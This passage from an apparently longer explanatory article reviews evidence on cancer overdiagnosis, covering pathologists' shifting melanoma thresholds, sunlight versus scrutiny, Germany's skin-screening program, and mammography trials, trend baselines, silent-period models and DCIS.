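Pathologists diagnose melanoma by examining a thin slice of the biopsied skin under a microscope. Many moles have abnormal features but are not cancer. Pathologists call these dysplastic nevi and grade how abnormal, or atypical, they look. A severely atypical nevus can closely resemble an early melanoma, and no single feature separates the two.

The best way to find out whether the diagnostic threshold has moved is to have pathologists re-read old slides. *Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas* (2012) describes such an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital, using 40 slides from 1988 to 1990. The hospital's pathologists had originally diagnosed 11 as thin melanomas and 29 as severely atypical nevi. About 20 years later, nine pathologists who specialize in skin read the same slides and diagnosed melanoma in an average of 18.

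The changes went almost entirely one way, whereas inconsistent reading would have produced changes in both directions. A majority of the nine readers upheld the diagnosis in all 11 original melanomas, and a majority also diagnosed melanoma in 4 of the 29 nevi. The effect is probably smaller in everyday practice, because the researchers had picked nevi that already looked close to melanoma. They also made the readers choose between melanoma and not melanoma, with one slide per case and no information about the patient. A doctor who is forced to choose may prefer to call a doubtful lesion cancer.

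*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) examined how closely pathologists agree with one another. In the study, 187 pathologists from ten states each read a set of 48 slides, drawn from 240 skin biopsies. At least eight months later, 118 of them unknowingly read the same set again. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes and compared them with the consensus of three experienced dermatopathologists.

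| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agreed on second reading | Another pathologist agreed | Matched the expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| Moderately atypical mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Early invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| More advanced invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

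Pathologists were fairly consistent about ordinary moles and advanced melanomas, but much less consistent about the lesions in between. These include melanoma in situ and early invasive melanoma, which together outnumber all other melanomas. In one case, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms for the same slide.

Elmore and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases, so they also reweighted the results to match ordinary practice, where most biopsies show harmless moles. They estimated that the expert panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses, lower 8% to a less serious class and raise 9% to a more serious one. Because these errors roughly balance, disagreement alone would not raise incidence. It rises when pathologists as a group become more inclined to diagnose cancer, as the Massachusetts General readers apparently had.

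The balance is less reassuring for someone just diagnosed with melanoma. The panel would have reclassified 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses as ordinary or moderately atypical moles. Strictly speaking, those are misdiagnoses rather than overdiagnoses, but the two are hard to tell apart in melanoma because no biological test can settle who is right. The same ambiguity affects AI models trained on pathologists' diagnoses.

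*Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, a review by pathologists, cites a group of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with very thin melanomas, none of whom died of melanoma within seven years. The review treats this as direct evidence of overdiagnosis. However, doctors normally remove such melanomas, and surgery may have cured some dangerous ones, so even long follow-up cannot establish whether they were overdiagnosed.

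### Whether sunlight can explain the rise

Welch, Mazer and Adamson (2021) argued in *The Rapid Rise in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnoses* that closer scrutiny by doctors was the main cause of the increase, and that ultraviolet light could not be the main cause. They started from published estimates of how various exposures affect the risk of melanoma, which the website Science-Based Medicine lists. Having been sunburned roughly doubles the risk (a relative risk of 2.03). Intermittent sun exposure multiplies it by 1.61, first using a tanning bed before the age of 35 by 1.59, and ever using one by 1.2. Chronic exposure, such as that of outdoor workers, makes almost no difference (0.95).

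If an exposure multiplies risk by *R* and a share *p* of the population has had it, incidence is proportional to 1 + *p*(*R* − 1). Incidence can therefore rise at most by a factor of *R*, when *p* goes from 0 to 1. So if sunburn doubles the risk of melanoma, incidence would only have doubled even if no American in the 1970s had ever been sunburned and every American today has been.

Martin Weinstock, a dermatologist and epidemiologist at Brown University, fairly objects that these risk estimates depend on people's memories of their time in the sun. Errors in memory can bias the estimates either way. Vague memories blur the difference between exposed and unexposed people, which makes sunlight look less harmful than it is. Patients who search their past for a cause may also report more exposure than healthy people do, which makes sunlight look more harmful. Several exposures could also have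 increased together. Multiplying the risks for sunburn, intermittent sun and early tanning-bed use gives a 5.2-fold increase, but this assumes that all three went from nobody to everybody and acted independently, and they clearly overlap.

The argument is weaker for invasive melanoma alone, because a 2.4-fold increase is much closer to what ultraviolet light could produce. More sun exposure might explain a good part of that increase. Ultraviolet light is a much less likely explanation for in situ melanoma, which Undark reports is 50 times as common as in 1975.

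Welch, Mazer and Adamson also point out that melanomas outside the skin have not become more common, although they arise from the same type of cell as those in the skin. This rules out a cause that affects pigment cells everywhere in the body. It doesn't help distinguish the effect of sunlight from that of diagnostic scrutiny, because both mainly involve the skin.

### Using trends in Black patients to estimate overdiagnosis

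Better treatment can hide a real increase in dangerous melanoma by reducing deaths. Adamson, Suarez and Welch (2022) tried to remove this effect in *Estimating Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Using Trends Among Black and White Patients* by using Black Americans as a comparison group. Black Americans rarely get melanoma and rarely have skin checks, so the researchers used the fall in their melanoma death rate to measure how much medical care had improved.

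They then estimated how much deaths among White Americans would have risen if care had not improved, and treated that as the true rise in the disease. They counted any increase in diagnoses beyond that as overdiagnosis.

| Change from 1975 to 2014 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, White patients | × 4.01 | × 5.97 |
| Deaths, White patients | × 1.02 | × 1.49 |
| Deaths, Black patients | × 0.76 | × 0.72 |
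| Estimated deaths among White patients if care had not improved | × 1.6 | more than × 2 |
| Share of White patients' melanomas overdiagnosed in 2014 | 59% (95% confidence interval 45–70%) | 60% (32–75%) |

For White women, a 1.6-fold rise in real disease and a 4.01-fold rise in diagnoses mean that about 40% of the diagnoses in 2014 (1.6 / 4.01) were of cancers that mattered and the rest were overdiagnosis. Simply dividing the change in deaths among White women by the change among Black women gives a rise in real disease of only 1.34-fold and overdiagnosis of 67%. Adamson and colleagues fitted trends across the whole period instead of comparing its two ends, which presumably explains why their estimate of overdiagnosis is lower.

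The table also shows that mortality was flat only on average. Deaths rose by almost half among White men, and by the researchers' own estimate, dangerous melanoma more than doubled in this group. Overdiagnosis and a real increase in dangerous melanoma therefore seem to have happened together.

The method assumes that care improved equally for Black and White patients, but there is good reason to doubt this. Culp and Lunsford (2019), in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, found that the two groups tend to get different kinds of melanoma. Among melanomas with a specific recorded subtype, 46% of those in Black patients and 2% of those in White patients were acral lentiginous, a type that grows on the palms and soles and under the nails and may be unrelated to sunlight. Superficial spreading melanoma, which has a much better outlook, made up 29% of melanomas in Black patients and 79%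 in White patients. The size of these differences is uncertain because the records gave no specific subtype for almost two-thirds of the Black patients.

If treatment improved more for superficial spreading melanoma than for the acral type, the fall in Black patients' deaths underestimates the progress in treating White patients, and the study overestimates overdiagnosis. Earlier detection could also make the estimate too high, because White patients had far more skin checks, some of which may have saved lives. However, Culp and Lunsford found that once melanoma had spread to distant organs, five-year survival was almost identical, at 19.0% for Black patients and 19.8% for White patients. Treatment therefore seems to have been about equally ineffective in both groups, at least for the most advanced disease.

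The estimate assumes that better care cut White patients' risk of dying by about a quarter. If care had instead halved that risk, dividing the change in deaths by 0.5 would give a real rise in melanoma of about 2-fold in women and 3-fold in men, and about half of the diagnoses would still be surplus. There would be no overdiagnosis only if treatment and early detection had cut the risk of death by three-quarters by 2014. *Study Reports Melanoma Overdiagnosis in White Patients* (Jesitus, 2022) explains that Adamson and colleagues ended their analysis in that year because the drugs that transformed the treatment of advanced melanoma began to lower death rates afterwards. A reduction that large is therefore hard to believe, although the exact figure of 60% deserves little confidence.

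Adamson has acknowledged the limits of using Black Americans as the standard. *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA* (2024), by Adamson, Naik and colleagues, instead compared White Americans' lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in 1975 and 2018, after adjusting for longer lives and changes in risk factors. The risk doubled in men, from 3.2% to 6.4%, and almost tripled in women, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Counting the excess as overdiagnosis gives 49.7% of men's melanomas and 64.6% of women's in 2018, or about 83,000 people. This method needs no comparison group, but if the researchers underestimated the growth in sun exposure, they counted some of the real increase in melanoma as overdiagnosis.

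Most of the excess was in situ melanoma. The lifetime risk of an in situ diagnosis rose from 0.17% to 2.7% in men and from 0.08% to 2.0% in women. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the lifetime risk of invasive melanoma, which rose less, from about 3.0% to 3.7% in men and from about 1.5% to 2.5% in women. By this rough calculation, less than a fifth of invasive melanomas in men and about two-fifths in women were overdiagnosed.

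Other researchers' estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies whose estimates ranged from 29% to 60%. The 2022 American figures are at the top of that range.

### Differences between ages and generations

Kurtansky, Dusza and colleagues (2022), in *An epidemiologic analysis of melanoma overdiagnosis in the United States, 1975–2017*, also studied White Americans but divided them by age, sex and year of birth. A change in medical practice should affect people of many ages at around the same time, which epidemiologists call a period effect. A change in habits, such as more sunbathing in childhood, should affect people born in particular years and persist as they age, which is called a cohort effect.

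The trends in women aged 55 to 74 best fitted overdiagnosis alone. In younger people, the trends suggested overdiagnosis combined with a falling risk of the disease, and in older men they suggested overdiagnosis combined with a rising risk. Deaths showed cohort effects in both sexes, so the risk of dangerous melanoma probably changed from one generation to the next. Diagnoses showed a clear cohort effect in men but a much weaker one in women, which suggests that changes in medical practice had more influence on women's diagnoses.

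These results fit the rise in deaths among White men that Adamson and colleagues found. They also complicate Welch's argument that better treatment is unlikely to balance a real increase in disease year after year. Melanoma deaths fell among younger people while they rose among older men, which accounts for part of the balance. A single percentage for each sex doesn't show this difference, and may be too high for older men and too low for some other groups.

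### Germany's national screening program

No randomized trial has tested whether skin checks prevent deaths. Melanoma deaths are rare enough that such a trial would have to be enormous. The nearest substitute is data from Germany, which has screened its population for skin cancer since 2008.

The program grew out of a pilot that ran from July 2003 to June 2004 in Schleswig-Holstein, a northern state of 2.8 million people. About 19% of the population took part, and diagnoses of invasive melanoma rose by 34%. Five years later, according to Practical Dermatology's *Support for Population-Based Skin Cancer Screenings*, melanoma mortality was 0.79 per 100,000 in men, compared with an expected 2.00, and 0.66 in women, compared with 1.30. NEJM Clinician notes that mortality had stayed the same in the rest of Germany.

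A benefit that large was never very plausible. If participants had an average risk of dying of melanoma and screening had prevented every one of their deaths, statewide mortality would have fallen by 19%. The reported rates were 60% below expectation in men and 49% below in women. Participants may have been at higher risk than average, and the publicity may have led other people to see their doctors, but these effects would have to be very strong to explain the difference. Rates this low also amount to only a few dozen deaths a year in a state of that size, so chance could have changed them considerably. Phillips reports that the apparent benefit disappeared with longer follow-up.

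By then Germany had acted on the early results. Since July 2008, its public health insurers have paid for people aged 35 and over to have a full-body skin check every two years from a dermatologist or a specially trained family doctor. *Skin cancer in Germany* reports about 7.5 million such checks a year between 2011 and 2015.

*Association of early-stage incidence and mortality in malignant melanoma* (2023) compared 244 German counties and found that diagnoses of in situ and thin melanomas rose by 69% between 2005–2007 and 2008–2010, while mortality showed no trend over time. If finding more early melanomas prevented deaths, mortality should have fallen most in the counties where early diagnoses rose most. There was a slight tendency in that direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

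*Population Skin Cancer Screening and Melanoma Mortality Rates* (Hübner et al., 2026) compared Germany with nine neighboring countries that have no such program. The comparison excluded Schleswig-Holstein, in case the pilot had a lasting effect there. Between 2009 and 2022, melanoma mortality fell by 1.8% a year in Germany (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.3%) and by 2.2% a year in the neighboring countries (1.6% to 2.8%). The difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.42).

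Low participation makes a benefit hard to detect. Only about 32% of eligible Germans have the check in any two-year period. If screening cut melanoma deaths among participants by a fifth, deaths in the whole population would fall by about 6%. Spread over 13 years, that would make melanoma mortality in Germany fall about half a percentage point a year faster. The reported *P* value implies a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way, so an effect of that size would only just be compatible with the result. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit, such as the one the pilot seemed to show, and weaker evidence against a small one.

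Comparisons between countries have other weaknesses. People in neighboring countries can have their skin checked without a national program, and hospitals in different countries may have adopted the new melanoma drugs at different speeds. Pharmacy Times' *Study Results Demonstrate Population-Based Effects of SCS on Melanoma Mortality Minimal* reports that Germans who attend screening tend to be healthier than those who don't, so the program may miss some of the people who would gain most from it.

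In a November 2026 conference paper, *The Impact of Germany's 2008 Nationwide Skin Cancer Screening Program*, Martinez tried to make a fairer comparison. Martinez combined data from several countries without national screening, mainly Italy, Austria and Spain, in proportions that closely reproduced German melanoma mortality before 2008. After 2008, German mortality was 0.5% to 6.5% higher than in this "synthetic Germany", depending on which earlier years Martinez matched. Computer simulations had predicted that screening would cut deaths by 14% to 17% within five years.

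### How dermatologists have replied

Few dermatologists deny that overdiagnosis happens. Weinstock told Undark that some of the increase was certainly overdiagnosis, but that ultraviolet light had also caused a real increase, and that too many biopsies and misleading diagnoses were "a price that's worth paying" to reduce deaths. Bruce Thiers, then president of the American Academy of Dermatology, pointed out that melanoma kills 20 Americans a day and that doctors cannot reliably tell which spots will turn deadly. He thought that removing a doubtful spot is a small burden on the patient and brings peace of mind.

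The comparison with thyroid cancer partly supports this reply. Removing a mole is a far smaller operation than removing the thyroid, and it doesn't leave the patient dependent on hormone tablets. But the German results give little sign that skin checks reduce deaths, and if they don't, patients undergo even this smaller operation without benefit. The diagnosis itself can also cause lasting anxiety and make life insurance harder to get. Laura Ferris, who led the Pennsylvania study, worries that because dermatologists are in short supply, checking healthy people may delay appointments for patients at higher risk.

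Another reply comes from Sancy Leachman, who directs a melanoma research program in Oregon, and several colleagues. They argue that melanoma can kill at a smaller size than most cancers and that a thin one can quickly become thick. If that were true of most thin melanomas, removing so many of them should by now have reduced the number of invasive ones. *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* applies this test to Americans who are not White and finds that in situ diagnoses rose sharply, while invasive melanoma stayed level or increased, depending on the group. Among White Americans, Kurtansky and colleagues found that invasive melanoma had recently leveled off in people under 45 and in men aged 45 to 54. Early removal may have contributed, but so may a falling risk of the disease in younger generations.

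Jeffrey Weber, a melanoma specialist at New York University, told The Hospitalist (2022) that many Americans now have their melanomas found early and cured by surgery, which "hardly constitutes overdiagnosis". He assumes that those melanomas were dangerous. Anthony Olszanski, an oncologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center, criticized the use of Black patients as a control group but still thought the field needed guidelines to reduce overdiagnosis.

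Robert Swerlick, a dermatologist at Emory University who raised the problem in the 1990s, thinks those who want more screening should have to show that it helps. Adamson would limit screening to people at high risk, such as older White men and people with many atypical moles. Leachman and colleagues also favor taking risk into account. They expect this would find more melanomas per person screened and cause fewer overdiagnoses. But doctors have no widely accepted definition of high risk. Weinstock would rather train family doctors to check everyone's skin at routine visits.

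## Breast cancer: separating lives saved from unnecessary diagnoses

Breast cancer differs from thyroid cancer and melanoma because deaths have fallen substantially and randomized trials support some benefit from screening. Among American women aged 40 and over, breast cancer mortality fell from 71 to 51 per 100,000 between the late 1970s and the late 2000s. Researchers disagree about how much of this fall came from mammography screening and how much from better treatment. They disagree even more about overdiagnosis, with published estimates ranging from 0% to 54%.

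### What randomized trials found about deaths

Researchers in several countries have run large trials of mammography since the 1960s. An independent British panel pooled their results in 2012 and estimated that inviting women to screening cut breast cancer deaths by about 20%. A working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer also concluded that mammography reduces breast cancer deaths in women aged 50 to 74.

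The individual trials produced different results. *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* used a Swedish trial to estimate that screening 1,000 women seven times over 20 years prevents 8.8 deaths. The Canadian National Breast Screening Study found no benefit. Between 1980 and 1985, it randomly assigned 89,835 women aged 40 to 59 to annual mammograms for about five years or to a control group that received none. *Twenty five year follow-up for breast cancer incidence and mortality* (Miller, Wall and colleagues, 2014) reported 500 breast cancer deaths in the mammography group and 505 in the control group. The death rates were almost identical (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.12).

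Survival rates were misleading here too. Among women diagnosed during the screening period, 25-year survival was 70.6% in the mammography group and 62.8% in the control group.

The result is weaker evidence against mammography than it first appears. Women in their fifties in the control group had annual breast examinations by trained staff, so for them the trial measured only what mammography adds to a careful examination. Many of the deaths were from cancers diagnosed long after screening stopped, and the screening had little chance of preventing those deaths. For cancers diagnosed during the screening period, the hazard ratio was 1.05, with a confidence interval (0.85 to 1.30) that allows for a 15% reduction in deaths.

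Critics, many of them radiologists, also allege that the mammograms were poor quality and that staff steered women with lumps into the mammography group. Nurses or doctors examined each woman's breasts before the random assignment, so this was possible. Such steering would have added deaths to the mammography group and hidden a benefit.

Among women whose cancers were found in the first round, deaths were indeed more common in the mammography group (hazard ratio 1.47). But mammography finds some lethal cancers earlier, so more deaths in that group would be traced to first-round cancers even if the assignment was fair. Miller and colleagues reply that the trial shows no clear benefit even when first-round cancers are excluded (hazard ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.16). They add that after screening ended, 5.8% of the mammography group and 5.9% of the control group developed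 breast cancer. This suggests that the two groups had the same underlying risk, but this comparison would not reveal a small number of women who already had cancer when they joined.

The University of Toronto appointed a panel to examine the allegations, and the panel interviewed 15 people in 2022 and 2023. In *Expert review Panel*, Kalager (2024) reports that the panel could not find the books recording the original assignments. One informant quoted in the complaint had not worked on the trial. Excluding the Canadian results would make the pooled benefit somewhat larger.

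All the trials in the pooled estimate are old, and treatment has improved since then. If doctors can now cure more cancers after a woman notices a lump, finding them earlier saves fewer lives. More recent evidence comes from comparing women who attend screening with women who don't, but these groups differ in other ways.

*Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (Wang, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) followed 41,330 Australian women first invited to screening in 1994 or 1995. It estimated that 14 of every 1,000 women who attended from age 50 would die of breast cancer by age 85, compared with 34 of every 1,000 who did not. This 58% reduction is far larger than in the trials. But before adjustment for age, the women who attended also had a 42% lower death rate from other causes, which mammography cannot prevent. They were younger and probably healthier to begin with, and the researchers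 could adjust only for age, neighborhood wealth and remoteness.

### Counting extra cancers

Researchers estimate overdiagnosis in two main ways. One, the excess-incidence method, compares the number of cancers diagnosed with and without screening, as researchers did in the Mayo Clinic's lung trial. Fewer late cancers should in time offset the extra early ones, and any remaining surplus is overdiagnosis.

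The main difficulty in measuring overdiagnosis is waiting long enough for lead time to run out. When the Canadian trial stopped screening, the mammography group had 142 more invasive cancers than the control group (666 versus 524). Fifteen years after enrollment, the excess had fallen to 106, and it stayed there. Stopping the count when screening ended would have overestimated overdiagnosis by about a third.

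*A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) shows the same process in England, where women have a mammogram every three years. In the year after a mammogram, women had 2.34 times the odds of a breast cancer diagnosis of women who had never been screened. In the second year they had only 0.40 times the odds of never-screened women, because the mammogram had already found many of the cancers that would have appeared then. The odds returned to the unscreened level after about seven years.

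A population that is still being screened therefore has a surplus of diagnoses even if nobody is overdiagnosed. Some of the later deficit that offsets this surplus appears only in women too old for the program, so a study restricted to women of screening age will miss it. In *Overdiagnosis among women attending a population-based mammography screening program*, Falk, Hofvind and colleagues (2013) accounted for this in Norway by offsetting the excess during screening with the deficit after women left the program. In the Australian study, the researchers attributed 28% of screened women's cancers to screening when they counted up to age 60, and 21% when they counted up to 85.

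Long follow-up brings other problems. Canadian provinces began their own screening programs between 1988 and 1998, and any overdiagnosis they caused in the control group would have reduced the difference between the groups. Chance also affects this difference more as ordinary cancers accumulate. Over the whole study, doctors diagnosed 3,250 cancers in the mammography group and 3,133 in the control group. That difference of 117 has a margin of error of roughly 157, so the trial alone cannot prove any lasting excess.

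### American trends and the disputed baseline

*Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence* (Bleyer and Welch, 2012) gives the best-known estimate for the United States. It compares cancer registry figures for women aged 40 and over from before mammography was common with those from three decades later.

| Stage at diagnosis | Cases per 100,000 women, 1976–1978 | Cases per 100,000 women, 2006–2008 |
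|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 7 | 56 |
| Localized: invasive, but still within the breast | 105 | 178 |
| Regional: mostly spread to nearby lymph nodes | 85 | 78 |
| Distant: spread to other organs | 17 | 17 |

Early-stage diagnoses (the first two rows) rose by 122 per 100,000, while late-stage diagnoses fell by only 8. If the underlying amount of disease stayed the same, the remaining 114 early-stage diagnoses per 100,000 were overdiagnoses, or about 35% of all diagnoses in the later period.

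However, breast cancer may have become more common for reasons unrelated to screening. To allow for this, Bleyer and Welch looked at women under 40, who rarely have mammograms, and found that breast cancer incidence in this group had grown by 0.25% a year. They applied that growth to older women and removed a temporary rise caused by hormone therapy after menopause. They estimated that 31% of diagnoses in 2008 were overdiagnoses, affecting more than 70,000 women. The estimate fell to 26% when they doubled the growth rate, and to 22% when they also used the highest late-stage incidence on record as the baseline.

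Daniel Kopans, a Harvard radiologist and prominent defender of mammography, objected that even these growth rates were too low. He argued that breast cancer incidence had been rising by about 1% a year since the 1940s, long before mass screening began, and would have kept rising without it.

His objection makes a large difference. If incidence had grown 1% a year without any screening, it would have risen 35% over three decades, from 207 invasive cancers per 100,000 in the late 1970s to about 279. That is slightly more than doctors actually diagnosed, so there would be no excess of invasive cancer. Overdiagnosis would be about 12% of diagnoses, all of it DCIS.

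Bleyer and Welch give two arguments against a growth rate as high as Kopans's. It is well above the confidence interval for women under 40 (0.04% to 0.47%), and the incidence of distant cancer stayed level for three decades, which would be surprising if dangerous disease had become a third more common. But cancer in younger women may follow a different trend, and distant cancer could also have stayed level because screening caught enough cancers early to offset a real increase. The two effects would have had to balance closely for 30 years, so Kopans's figure is hard to accept in full. The large excess of DCIS remains under any plausible baseline, but the estimated amount of invasive overdiagnosis depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

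Other countries face the same problem. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a study of Norway's program, assumes that without overdiagnosis, breast cancer incidence would have stayed at its 1980–1985 level. If Norwegian women's underlying risk has risen since then, the study wrongly counts some of the resulting cancers as overdiagnosed.

Denmark allows a better comparison because for many years it offered screening to only about a fifth of its population. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) compared areas with and without the program and found overdiagnosis of 35% among women aged 50 to 69, before adjusting for other differences. A later Danish study, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, found that screening had not reduced the incidence of tumors over 20 mm. Its estimates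 of overdiagnosis for invasive cancer alone ranged from 14.7% to 38.6%.

In 2016, Welch and different colleagues reanalyzed the American data using tumor size instead of stage. According to The ASCO Post's *Mammography-Detected Small Breast Cancers May Represent Overdiagnosis*, the incidence of tumors of at least 2 cm fell from 145 to 115 per 100,000 women, while that of smaller tumors, including in situ cancers, rose from 82 to 244. If 30 of the 162 extra small tumors would have grown large, the other 132, or about 37% of all diagnoses, were overdiagnosed. The researchers assumed that the underlying incidence had not changed, so Kopans's objection applies to this estimate too.

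They also used tumor size to estimate why fewer women were dying. Among women with large tumors, the risk of dying within ten years of diagnosis had fallen considerably, and they attributed this mainly to treatment. They calculated that better treatment of these tumors prevented about 17 deaths per 100,000 women, and that the fall in the number of large tumors prevented about 8. Treatment would then account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

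Other evidence suggests that treatment caused much of the fall in breast cancer deaths. Breast cancer mortality fell by 42% among women under 40, who were mostly unscreened, compared with 28% among older women. But the estimate of screening's share depends on the same disputed baseline for incidence. If incidence would have grown by 1% a year without screening, then screening prevented about 44 late-stage cancers per 100,000 women, rather than 8, and could have prevented many more deaths. Estimates from seven modelling groups of screening's share of the fall in deaths range from 28% to 65%.

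### Modelling how long cancers stay silent

The other way to estimate overdiagnosis is to model how long a cancer can be detected by mammography before it causes symptoms. Researchers then use death rates to calculate how many women would die of something else during that period.

Suppose that a cancer's silent period lasts *T* years on average and has the same chance of ending each year, and that a woman's yearly risk of dying from another cause is *m*. The chance that she dies before the cancer causes symptoms is *mT* / (1 + *mT*). For a woman in her seventies, with *m* at 3%, that chance is about 17% if *T* is 6.6 years and about 8% if *T* is 3 years. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated length of the silent period.

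Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, estimated the silent period from the records of 35,986 American women, who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 breast cancers. If a woman has three clear mammograms and the fourth shows cancer, either it arose after the third or it arose earlier and the mammograms missed it. The researchers combined such possibilities across all the women to find the combination of cancer onset, test sensitivity and silent period that best explained the records.

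They also allowed for the possibility that some cancers never progress. Fred Hutch's *Getting real(istic) about overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* (2022) explains that most earlier studies had ignored this possibility and used a single average silent period.

The model estimated that progressive cancers have an average silent period of 6.6 years. For women screened every two years from age 50 to 74, it predicted that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers would be overdiagnosed (95% interval 9.4% to 26.5%). About 6 percentage points of this came from cancers that would never progress, and the other 9 from progressive cancers in women who would die of something else first. The overdiagnosed share therefore rose with age, from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last.

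The main weakness is that different explanations can fit the same records. If screening finds many cancers and few appear between screens, most cancers may have a long silent period, or some may never progress. Ryser and colleagues checked whether their data could separate these explanations, but their estimate of the share of cancers that never progress was still imprecise, at 4.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 14.8%. About half the women had only one mammogram, and just 73 cancers appeared between screens. When they assumed that every cancer progresses, their estimate of overdiagnosis fell to 10.9%.

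Other models have given much lower figures. *Overdiagnosis in the population-based organized breast cancer screening program* (Wu, Törnberg and colleagues, 2018) modelled screening in Stockholm and, according to Ryser and colleagues, estimated overdiagnosis at below 1%.

### Comparing women who attend screening with women who don't

Researchers who compare individual women don't have to guess a national trend or the length of the silent period. But women who choose screening may have a different risk of cancer from those who don't, and even a small difference can affect the result.

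Blyuss and colleagues compared the screening histories of 57,493 English women with breast cancer and 105,653 controls of the same age from the same areas. They estimated that 9.5% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 17.2%). However, women whose last mammogram was more than nine years earlier had 5% higher odds of breast cancer than women who had never been screened. The researchers reasoned that screening could not cause new cancers that long afterwards, so women who attend screening must have a slightly higher underlying risk. After they corrected for this, the estimate fell to 3.7% (0.8% to 17.4%).

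The correction is reasonable but uncertain. The confidence interval for that 5% difference ran from 1% lower odds to 11% higher, so there may have been no difference to correct. The study is good evidence that overdiagnosis in the English program is modest, but it cannot distinguish well between 4% and 10%.

Estimates of overdiagnosis are much higher for older women, who have less time left for a cancer to cause symptoms. *Estimating Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis After Screening Mammography Among Older Women* (Richman, Long and colleagues, 2023) followed 54,635 American women aged 70 and over, all screened in 2002, for up to 15 years. It compared those who had another screening mammogram within three years with those who did not.

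| Age | Cancers per 100 women who continued screening | Cancers per 100 women who did not | Estimated overdiagnosis | Estimate with a stricter definition of screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–74 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 31% | 15% |
| 75–84 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 47% | 36% |
| 85 and over | 2.8 | 1.3 | 54% | 44% |

The stricter definition is needed because insurance records do not always show why a woman had a mammogram. If she had one because of a lump, counting it as screening makes screening appear to cause extra cancers. The stricter definition excludes more of these mammograms, but it probably also excludes some that were done for screening.

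The women who stopped screening were also frailer. In the youngest group, 56% of them died during the study, compared with 38% of those who continued. Women who die early have less time to be diagnosed with cancer, which exaggerates the excess in the screened group. A different statistical treatment of these deaths reduced the three estimates to 22%, 36% and 43%. But 30% of the women aged 70 to 74 who were counted as unscreened had a screening mammogram in the first three years of follow-up, which would have made the excess look smaller.

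The study found no statistically significant difference in breast cancer deaths at any age, but it had too few deaths to rule out a benefit. No randomized trial has tested mammography in women aged 75 and over.

### Ductal carcinoma in situ

DCIS, a cancer confined to the milk ducts, rarely causes a lump, but mammograms often show tiny calcium deposits around it. It makes up about a quarter of breast cancers found in countries with screening programs.

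Doctors almost always treat DCIS, usually with surgery and often with radiation as well, so they rarely see what it would have done if left alone. Researchers therefore have little direct evidence for modeling DCIS, although some trials are now monitoring low-risk cases.

*Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2025) modelled screening every two years in the Netherlands and estimated that 20% of DCIS was overdiagnosed. But when the same model used other definitions of overdiagnosis from published research, the estimates ranged from 18% to 94%.

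Much of this variation comes from how researchers count overdiagnosed cases, as the published percentages show. For every 100 cases of DCIS eventually diagnosed in women who are screened, about 74 are found by mammography, 7 through symptoms, and 19 only after they have become invasive cancer. Without screening, doctors would diagnose about 80 cases in the same women, 25 as DCIS and 55 as invasive cancer. The difference of 20 cases gives the estimate of 20%. If researchers ignore the invasive cancers that screening prevented, they compare 81 cases diagnosed as DCIS with 25 and get 56%. If they count every screen-detected case as overdiagnosed, they get 74%.

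The lowest of these figures uses the soundest definition, because preventing invasive cancer is the reason for treating DCIS. But it depends on the model being right about what happens without screening. The model implies that symptoms alone would reveal about 31% as many cases of DCIS as doctors find with screening. In the American figures above, the incidence of DCIS before mammography was about 12% of its later level. If symptoms reveal DCIS less often than the model implies, the share of overdiagnosis could be higher. Estimates from five American models range from 34% to 72%.

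DCIS may also account for most breast cancer overdiagnosis. According to Ryser and colleagues, it makes up about 20% of screen-detected cancers, and 70% to 80% of it may never progress or may grow very slowly. That alone could produce an overdiagnosis rate of about 15%, which matches their overall estimate. They therefore suggest that overdiagnosis of invasive cancer may be uncommon. But most of the overdiagnosis in their model came from women who would have died of other causes before the cancer caused symptoms, which can happen with invasive cancer too. In the Australian study, 15 of the 25 extra cancers per 1,000 screened women were invasive.

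Finding extra DCIS with AI, or with any other more sensitive way of reading mammograms, is worthwhile only if enough of it would have become dangerous.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of overdiagnosis differ partly because they use different denominators. The Canadian trial's 106 extra cancers are 3% of all cancers in the mammography group over 25 years, 16% of those diagnosed during the screening period, and 22% of those found by screening. If all 106 were too small to feel, as Miller and colleagues suppose, they are 50% of the cancers that only mammography could find. Bleyer and Welch's 31% is a share of all breast cancers. About 60% of American breast cancers were found by screening, so their estimate would be about 52% of those.

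Estimates of overdiagnosis can differ widely even when they come from the same trial. Bleyer and Welch cite follow-up of a trial in Malmö, Sweden, as showing that about a quarter of the cancers found by mammography were overdiagnosed. Blyuss and colleagues cite the same trial as showing a 10% excess of cancers in the group assigned to screening, and cite a later reanalysis that reduced the excess to 1%.

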